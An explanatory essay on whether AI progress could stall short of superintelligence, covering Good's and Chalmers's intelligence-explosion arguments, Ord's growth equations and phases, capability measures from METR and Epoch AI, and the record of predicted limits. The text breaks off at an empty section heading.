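# Could AI Progress Stall Before Superintelligence?

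## What it would mean for AI progress to stall

Superintelligence means an artificial intelligence (AI) system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists, but AI systems already write much of the code and run some of the experiments used to develop their successors, and people disagree about where that leads. If better systems speed up research, and faster research yields better systems, progress may continue to superintelligence. It may instead speed up for a while and then slow down, or reach a level that current methods cannot exceed, possibly in only some fields.

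By late 2026 the disagreement had moved from theory to particular companies. In May the AI developer Anthropic claimed that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its own software. Salvaggio (2026) recounts the claim with some suspicion in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and mentions it alongside the company's coming share offering. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had unusual access to Anthropic's data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic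 redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. A few days before the assessment, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to the essay *Iron Makes Iron*.

Forecasts differ widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, a view he defends in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), while Naam argues the sceptic's side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), by 22 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI, calls on governments to prepare for years of AI progress happening in months or less. It treats that outcome as uncertain, however, and does not rule out a stall. According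 to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper allows that hardware limits, the difficulty of automating all of the research, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent such rapid progress.

### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

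Many have since questioned Good's "unquestionably", as Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", acknowledges. One gap in Good's argument concerns the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 units better than itself, that successor designs one 5 units better, the next manages 2.5, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain never exceeds 20 units. Predicting an explosion therefore requires a further premise about how fast the gains shrink, if they shrink at all.

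The more important gap here is that Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it covers what happens after superintelligence, not how to get there. He thought designing the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Today's dispute is about whether systems that still fall short of the best researchers at part of the job can help enough for progress to reach superintelligence.

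Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing part or all of the research that produces better AI systems. Ord (2026) uses the term this broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The Indian Express reserves the term for a system that develops its own successor without any human intervention. Some of the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement "has started" is about which definition to use. It plainly has under the broad definition, but nothing that METR reported from Anthropic meets the narrow one, because human researchers remain in control there.

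An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each gain makes the next come faster, for a sustained period. Ord imagines AI speeding up research tenfold without changing the shape of the progress curve, so a decade of progress at the old rate would arrive every year, with many of the same dangers. This would not be an explosion because it would lack sustained feedback, but it would pack years of progress into months, which is what worries Chan and colleagues.

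### The trajectories as an equation

Let A stand for capability, measured somehow, and dA/dt for the rate at which it grows. Ord's general form for models of this feedback is

dA/dt = f(A)

In words, the speed of progress depends on the level that systems have already reached. If f(A) is proportional to A, growth is exponential. By the chain rule, the acceleration of A equals f′(A) × f(A), where f′ is the slope of f. While f is positive, then, progress gathers pace wherever f slopes upward and loses pace wherever f slopes downward. The peak of f marks the point of inflection. Call the level of superintelligence S. The trajectories differ in what f does on the way there:

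| Trajectory | Behaviour of f | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Progress runs on | Keeps rising up to S | Grows ever faster until it passes S |
| Slowdown | Rises, then falls, but stays above zero | Keeps growing, at a falling rate |
| Reversal | Turns negative | Falls |
| Barrier | Drops to zero below S | Levels off short of S |

A slowdown and a barrier can look alike for years, but they differ in how long it takes to reach superintelligence. Ord calculates this time by adding up 1/f(A) over all the capability levels in between. Gaining ten units of capability takes one year at a speed of ten units a year, ten years at a speed of one, and a century at a speed of a tenth. As long as f stays above some positive floor, the total is finite and superintelligence arrives late, but if f falls to zero below S, it never arrives. People use "stall" both for the barrier and for a slowdown so severe that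 it delays superintelligence by generations. The difference may not matter to someone planning for the next twenty years.

"Reversing" is more ambiguous. It can mean that acceleration gives way to deceleration, as when systems gain 15 points one year and 10 the next, even though they are better than ever. It can also mean that capability itself drops, so that next year's best available system does worse than today's. Only the second should be called a reversal. If f depends on A alone, a rising A can never start to fall, because it would first have to reach a level where f is zero, and there it would stop. Ord notes that dips become possible once f depends on time as well. A reversal therefore needs some change from outside the loop, such as the destruction of chip factories or a law that took the strongest systems out of use.

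Another problem with talk of slowdowns is that the shape of a progress curve depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and in those odds the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so a slowdown on one sensible scale may be steady growth on another. Stretching or squeezing the scale cannot, however, turn a halt or a fall into growth.

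The equation also models capability as rising smoothly, but real systems improve in steps. Ord defines the generation time as the time one round of self-improvement takes, from one system to its improved successor. If capability stays flat for less than a generation time, that isn't evidence of a stall.

### One number or many

So far we have treated capability as a single number, which is convenient but not very realistic. Ord points out that there is no agreed way to weigh different abilities into one ranking. Some researchers, including François Chollet, hold that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills, not in the skills themselves. It is more realistic to treat capability as a list of levels, one for each field, such as programming, mathematics, law or laboratory biology. Each field has its own equation, dAᵢ/dt = fᵢ(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ), in which progress in field i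 may depend on the levels in all the others. If training on mathematics makes a system better at law, the level in mathematics enters the equation for law. This effect, in which training on some tasks improves a system at tasks it was not trained on, is called transfer.

If AI progress is measured by a list of abilities rather than a single number, it can stop in one field and continue in another. Ord describes one way such a domain-specific barrier could arise. Much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a system attempts a task many times and receives a reward when a check confirms the result. The method suits tasks that can be checked, such as writing formal proofs or code with tests. Where no reliable check exists, performance may plateau, and Ord thinks even unlimited computing power might not help under current designs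 and training methods.

In this way, a system might solve practically everything in one field and stay below human level in another. If it lagged in many fields it would not be superintelligence, though the phrase "nearly every intellectual task" allows for a few exceptions. It also matters which fields lag. If the missing skill is one that AI research itself needs, such as judging which experiments are worth running, the weakness holds down f in every other field too and slows progress across all of them.

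### Where the curve flattens

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that growth goes on for ever. Exponential growth in the real world usually turns out, on a longer view, to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. The standard equation for such a curve, the logistic, subtracts a small term from exponential growth:

f(A) = kA − kA²/K

Here k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. If k = 1 per year and K = 100, the speed at level 1 is 0.99 units a year, against 1 for a pure exponential, a difference that no existing test of AI could detect. The speed peaks at 25 when A reaches 50, falls to 9 at level 90 (the same as at level 10), and is zero at level 100.

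Progress on that curve speeds up, slows down and then stops, and the position of S determines how much of this happens before superintelligence. If S is at 40, superintelligence arrives while progress is still speeding up. If S is at 80, it arrives after progress has slowed. If S is at 120, it never arrives. People who agree on the shape of the curve can therefore still disagree about whether AI will reach superintelligence.

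The dispute is therefore about how high the ceiling is relative to S, and the candidates Ord lists vary widely in height. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Resources are also finite, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Limits like these seem too high to stop progress below superintelligence, given that a human brain runs on a minute fraction of a star's output. Other candidates may be much lower, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the knowledge missing from training data because nobody puts it into words, and the shortcomings of whichever AI begins the process. Ord sketches an explosion in phases that ends on a plateau at "some high level", but does not specify that level further.

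Several of the lower ceilings are limits of particular methods rather than of intelligence itself. A barrier is a level that current methods cannot pass with any amount of effort, so a new kind of chip or learning algorithm could lift it. Anyone who predicts a lasting stall has to believe that such replacements will not come soon, if at all.

### Two measures of capability

Arguments about the trajectory of AI progress rely mainly on two measures. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It is meant to remain useful for longer than ordinary tests, which new systems soon ace. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, no single test was both easy enough to measure an early language model like GPT-2 and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7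 Sonnet, so METR combined three tests. One consists of 66 single steps of software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has problems on which most human experts can make progress given eight hours.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. AI systems tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, and a system's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the system takes. A later version, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

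The tasks are routine professional work at a computer, and Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures used in engineering. Even an infinite horizon would show only that a system does tasks of this kind with perfect reliability. It might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or creative work, none of which the tasks test. The longest tasks take people 16 hours, and METR does not accept estimates beyond that. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is low for most jobs.

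The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score combined from many benchmarks, that is, standard tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a 2025 paper, "A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks", as its basis. The technique belongs to the family of item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out a version for a companion index of mathematics. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

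σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 88% if the model's ability is two units higher and falls to 12% if it is two units lower. Epoch AI fits the values that best match the answers the models gave. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, this puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so models that never faced the same questions can be compared. The Capabilities Index applies the same method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. To match the companion index to it, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point means only a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

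Ability on such a scale is logarithmic, like Elo, so each extra unit multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor. Epoch AI also takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon before fitting trends. A straight line on either graph therefore represents exponential growth, in the odds of success on the first and in the time horizon on the second, even if the line looks disappointing.

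Epoch AI warns that both measures lean towards programming and mathematics, fields that AI companies have deliberately targeted and in which software can verify the answers. The index also combines the list of fields into one number, so it can rise because of progress in a few fields while others stall, and a barrier specific to one domain could go unnoticed for a long time. A curve may also flatten while the systems keep improving, because once the best models answer nearly every question in a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish them.

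## The case that nothing stops progress before superintelligence

Good began with a machine that was already superintelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took the argument back a stage, to machines that merely match people. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than any human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

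1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades. Each step also assumes that nothing prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He calls anything that would prevent this a "defeater", and his examples include a nuclear war, a ban on the research and a lack of interest. A government halt to AI development would therefore not refute his argument.

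For premise 1 he relies partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should manage it faster. Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level system. Some methods can't be extended beyond human level. A perfect copy of a human brain, for example, is only as intelligent as the original. But someone who reaches human level with a learning algorithm can usually improve the algorithm or train for longer. Developers build today's leading systems with machine learning, so if one of them reaches human level, premise 2 seems fairly likely to hold.

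The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose each system designs a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed ratio δ, and that superintelligence takes 100 times human intelligence. Then log_δ 100 generations are enough. At 10% a generation (δ = 1.1), that is 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, as in the objection to Good's argument, intelligence stays far below 100 times the human level. The two cases differ in whether they assume what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold until superintelligence is reached.

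Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. His version needs only one ability that can be used to build systems with more of that ability. In his example, good programmers might build systems that program better than they do, and those systems might do the same. Other abilities would also improve if they correlate with programming, or if skilled programmers can build systems that have them. This version fits the list of separate abilities better than Good's does, and it is close to what AI companies are now attempting.

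### Where Chalmers thinks the argument could fail

Chalmers finds it hard to believe that humans have nearly reached an upper limit to intelligence, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently arrived at the maximum. He also doubts that humans are too limited to build anything cleverer than themselves, because people already seem able to improve on themselves in particular abilities such as programming. That was speculative in 2010 and is much less so now. Small improvements might still lead to a local peak, from which every small change is for the worse. Chalmers answers that a design can vary in a great many directions, and that designers can also jump to a quite different design if they see a promising one.

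He takes diminishing returns more seriously, as the halving example suggests he should, but answers that small differences in ability can have large effects. The difference between Alan Turing and an average person was modest on the scale from mouse to superintelligence, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but a comparison between two people at one moment is weak evidence that the thousandth improvement to a computer is as easy to find as the tenth. The philosopher David Thorstad presses this objection. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the easiest discoveries come first, so later ones take more effort. AIs doing research would face the same problem as human researchers.

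As a fallback, Chalmers argues that speed may keep rising even if intelligence stops. He quotes an early calculation by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are themselves programs, the first doubling takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to 4, so speed would become infinite after four years. That is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that a great many researchers of roughly human ability, working at many times human speed, could have some of the effects of superintelligence.

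Chalmers also discussed two other kinds of obstacle. The self-amplifying ability might not correlate with anything people care about, so that AI gets rapidly better at programming without advancing science. People, or the machines themselves, might also choose not to continue. He thought this choice was more likely than any technical limit to prevent an intelligence explosion. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

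### Past human level in games

An engineer improving a program has no particular reason to stop at human level. Chess is the clearest example. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Transcendence* that IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and that two decades later AlphaZero far surpassed Stockfish, a former world champion among chess programs. The rate of progress did not noticeably change as programs passed the best human.

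AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself instead of copying human games, so human skill could not limit it. But chess is unusually well suited to this method, because the rules are exact, the result is definite, and a program can play as many practice games as its computers can run. A language model such as GPT-3 starts by learning to predict text that people have written, so one might expect it to do no better than those people.

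Zhang and colleagues tested that expectation in 2024, on models that are tiny by present standards. From a database of about a billion games that people had played on Lichess in 2023, they trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers did not show it a board, teach it the rules or tell it which players were strong. They had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, set to three levels of strength, and calculated its rating from the results.

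The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

The gain came from a setting called temperature, which controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, such a model can never outscore the best of the players it learned from, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which works like a majority vote. Suppose every player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that copies those frequencies also finds the best move 40% of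 the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time.

Voting removes errors only if people make different ones. If most players fall into the same trap, so does the model. Zhang and colleagues found that moves varied less in the games of players rated 1500 than in those of weaker players, and they think this explains why the model trained on the 1500 games failed. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but more than random slips separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. They also caution that the effect only removes errors, and they present no evidence that it yields solutions a human expert could not have found.

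So an imitator can surpass its teachers, but its advantage in this experiment was modest and vanished as the teachers improved. Majority voting does not look like a route to superintelligence. To get far beyond the best humans, a system has to learn from results instead of examples, as AlphaZero did. Developers now train language models this way too, through the reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that Ord describes. Human skill sets no obvious ceiling on tasks whose results can be checked, though it might still set one on other tasks.

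### The record of announced walls

People were claiming that neural networks had reached their limits long before language models existed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, could not do certain things, and they doubted that more complex networks would do much better. The proof was correct, but more complex networks turned out to do much better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tells this story in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus that became the best-known recent claim that deep learning was reaching its limits.

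Marcus disputed the idea that developers could reach human-like intelligence by making neural networks larger and feeding them more data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which language models predicted text better as they grew. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that the laws were only observed trends, which might stop holding as Moore's law arguably had. He thought this might already be happening, because larger models were no longer improving much on some measures of reasoning, common sense and truthfulness. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning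 the explicit rules and variables of ordinary software.

Three years later, AI systems were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If Marcus was claiming that deep learning had stopped improving at reasoning, those results clearly refuted him, since neural networks are still the core of those systems. He has since described his claim more narrowly, telling Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system with the full range of human abilities. Nobody has refuted that claim. Developers did build larger models, but they also changed how they trained them and gave them tools such as the ability to run code, which is a kind of symbol manipulation. His complaint about truthfulness has also held up better than his title, since chatbots still sometimes invent references.

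The next wall concerned only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. These reports may well have been correct about pretraining, but progress continued because developers had found something else to scale. OpenAI had already released an early version of o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. They learn to do so largely by reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions, which gave developers another way to turn computing power into better results.

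The third came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 to widespread disappointment. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport, a computer scientist, asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI did not get much better than this. A month earlier Epoch AI had launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of its collection of research-level mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at launch was about 5%. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

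The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 had 43 problems instead of 50. Errors in the test may therefore have caused some of the failures in 2025, but they cannot account for much of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and the best model of 2025 had failed all of them only because of the errors, the valid problems it failed would still have made up more than half of the tier.

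The FrontierMath results are the closest the record comes to refuting doubts about GPT-5 without a change of method. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* described AI companies as scaling up reinforcement learning on top of language models, which they had been doing before GPT-5. OpenAI has not published everything that went into its later models, so they may also have involved a new idea. FrontierMath also tests only problems with definite answers that a computer can check. Someone who doubted GPT-5 because it wrote dull prose or could not learn a job has no reason to change their mind because of these results.

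### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel changed his mind during 2026. In December 2025 he called himself "moderately bearish" about the short term. He thought that if AI were close to learning as people do, companies would not need to train it in one checkable skill after another. Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. That is a little short of superintelligence as defined here, but he expects the systems to pass that threshold soon afterwards. Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, sees a one-in-three chance of an immensely powerful superintelligence within a year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

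AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. By his account, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve a high-school competition problem in 2024, but won Olympiad gold in 2025. In 2026 they began to solve open problems, at first ones that perhaps nobody had seriously tried, and that autumn OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems but waits at least two years after publication before it pays, so mathematicians' verdict on this solution is not yet final. Even without this proof, the other results show that a field where AI looks hopeless can stop looking that way within three years.

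He thinks AI research will follow the same pattern. Much of it consists of trying many ideas, often borrowed from neighbouring fields, and keeping those that make training cheaper or models better. Success is easy to measure, because a developer can test a new training method by how well the resulting model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years before they did in 2017. Several of its ingredients were already known, and a tireless system that had read everything might have combined them.

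Ord objects that current systems prove things but show very little sign of asking profound questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but argues that the missing skill would matter less in AI research than in mathematics, where current systems have done well without it. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new concepts, whereas AI companies want better models and don't much mind whether anyone understands why a method works.

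This argument has some merit, and other evidence supports it. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data of a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. METR also found that AI already speeds up Anthropic's work. But reproducing a result is much easier than choosing which result to look for. Patel's analogy is also weaker for AI research than for mathematics, because checking a formal proof takes very little computing, whereas testing an idea about training requires training a model. An AI researcher with a thousand ideas a day would still have to wait for the results. When Patel and a student at Princeton compared the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026 to see which had contributed more to progress, the computing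 cost perhaps as much as $100,000. The companies' own experiments can be far larger than this modest study.

Cindy Wu, a sceptic on X, argued that most of the work lies in choosing a measure that captures intelligence and cannot be gamed, and that Patel had assumed this problem away. Patel replied that good learning methods are general, so their benefits show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, for example, and the same design turned out to work for writing text and generating images. He added that his study found better data to be the larger source of progress, and that the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering it and generating more of it, which did not require expertise in the subjects it covered. If he is right, AI systems could do that work as well.

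Patel says that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. He forecasts that systems with this narrow talent will make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He has been wrong before about what a mathematical milestone meant. In an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, Patel recalls asking him three years earlier if a system that won Olympiad gold wouldn't simply be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson had said that it would be just another benchmark, and Patel now concedes that Sanderson was right.

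### Will the next wall fall too?

If every wall so far has fallen, the next one probably will too, but it is less likely that all the remaining ones will. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate. If one starts with no idea how often walls fall, and then sees n out of n fall, the chance that the next m all fall is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Counting the four walls above as fallen, which is generous, the chance that the next one falls is 5/6, or 83%. But reaching superintelligence may require getting past several more, and nobody knows how many. The chance that the next five all fall is 5/10, or 50%.

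The calculation also assumes that future obstacles will resemble past ones. There is reason to doubt this, because the most impressive successes since 2024 have been in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. People also remember the obstacles that AI overcame and tend to leave out the complaints that are still true, such as the one about truthfulness.

Researchers got past both obstacles, but one took much longer than the other. After Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade, so someone who had predicted a stall that year would have been right for long enough to matter. Reasoning models, by contrast, were already available while newspapers were still reporting that pretraining was in trouble. The record supports the claim that people eventually find a way around obstacles much better than it supports any particular date.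 Optimists also have a poor record with dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky in 1996 expected the singularity by 2021. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus noted that by 2022 it had not replaced any radiologists.

Optimists need a reason to expect new methods to keep arriving on time, and Patel has one that nobody had in 1969, which is that AI systems will help look for them. It is less clear whether they can find a new method rather than refine an old one. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects them to become superhuman engineers within a few years and to make experiments much easier to run, but he doesn't think this will make the models dramatically different in kind. If the next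 obstacle is like the one in pretraining, a faster search through known ideas may well be enough to overcome it. If it needs an idea that is not yet in the literature, Ord's observation about profound questions becomes a much bigger problem for Patel than it was in mathematics.

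## The case that progress speeds up, then slows or reverses

Someone can accept most of Patel's argument and still expect progress to slow. AI systems may speed up the research that produces their successors, but each round of that research requires time, chips and money. Once developers can no longer shorten the rounds or get more chips and money, progress stops accelerating. That could happen before or after superintelligence.

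### Why the rounds cannot shrink to nothing

Ord argues that the generation time matters more to an intelligence explosion than the size of each improvement. Economists usually model the feedback as continuous, but Ord compares it to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps that are usually too short to notice. In AI research, the steps can last months or years.

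Let Aₙ be the level of capability after n rounds. Each round adds an amount that depends on the level already reached:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every round takes the same time, capability may grow extremely fast, but it can't become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous equation with f(A) = A², however, capability reaches infinity at a finite time.

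Ord proves that capability becomes infinite by some date only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't shrink quickly enough, because their sum grows without limit. The gains don't need to grow from one generation to the next, since adding one unit each time is enough if the generation times have a finite sum.

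Ord knows of nobody in the field who expects infinite capability, but his result shows that the most explosive forecasts depend on research rounds that keep getting shorter. He thinks the rounds will stop getting shorter well before their length reaches zero. Designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI system might redesign its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But the scaffold accounts for only a small part of a system's research ability, and improvements to it soon run out if the model stays the same. Automation could make all of these improvements much faster, but each probably takes some minimum time.

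Ord illustrates this with an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. The example uses the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's later calculation, in which computer speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, again after another six months, and so on, becoming infinite at year 4.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The first four doublings happen on schedule, since the fourth takes exactly three months. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which is 16-fold annual growth. Suppose also that chips can never run at more than 1,000 times the starting speed, and that each round's gain shrinks in proportion to the room left. The three versions compare as follows, with speed as a multiple of the starting speed:

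| Year | No floor | Floor of 3 months | Floor of 3 months, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 32 |
| 4.5 | – | 128 | 120 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 401 |
| 5.5 | – | 2,048 | 871 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | Almost 1,000 |

With the ceiling, progress is still speeding up at year 5 but has almost stopped by year 6. Someone who looked only at the first five years would have had little warning of the slowdown.

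The example is about the speed of computers, which is easier to model than intelligence. Ord makes the same point about recent economic models, which mostly describe AI getting cheaper to run. They predict an explosion in the amount of research labour, but it takes a further argument to show that this leads to systems that think better than people. Solomonoff also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, whereas chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep computers improving.

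### Ord's four phases

Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a sequence of four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work, so generation times fall. The growth rate itself rises, which makes growth faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. If each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
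4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve bends and flattens.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. That is consistent with the start of the second phase, but also with a one-off speed-up.

For the fourth phase, Ord subtracts a damping term from the growth equation, as the logistic curve does:

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

The damping term g(A) starts close to zero but later grows faster than f(A), and capability levels off where the two are equal. Damping could come from running out of improvements as a system nears the best achievable design. It could also come from the difficulty of managing such a large and complicated system, in which case progress could stop while far better designs remained possible.

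Standard economic models of research leave out this second term. They let ideas become harder to find, which slows growth but never stops it. Ord regards this unending growth as a side effect of the simple formula economists chose, so the models' forecasts are not evidence that AI progress will never level off.

The four phases don't determine whether the plateau lies above or below superintelligence. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, predicts a low plateau, at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. The essay lists limits on computing power, algorithms, data, scientific experiments and the predictability of the world, and points out that one such limit is enough to end exponential growth. Improvement also tends to tail off. In sorting algorithms, for example, the largest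 gain came between 1956 and 1959, when programmers moved from bubble sort to quicksort, and the improvements since then have been small.

A commenter on the essay agreed that the curve would be S-shaped but expected it to level off far above human ability. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, while computers run much faster, and a human brain has to fit through the birth canal. These are good reasons to doubt that human intelligence is near a natural limit, and they support Chalmers's view that it would be a strange coincidence if it were. The essay makes a good case that growth will eventually slow, but gives little reason to expect this to happen at human level. Even a superintelligence could not forecast the weather months ahead, but it could still beat people at nearly every intellectual task.

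The essay's argument about experiments is better. A chess program that plays against itself learns as fast as its computer runs, but a faster computer doesn't shorten a drug trial or a test of a new chip. The essay predicts that AI will produce many good hypotheses and then have to wait for the results. In Ord's terms, this wait sets a minimum generation time, which limits how fast capability can grow but not how high.

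### What happens when inputs grow more slowly

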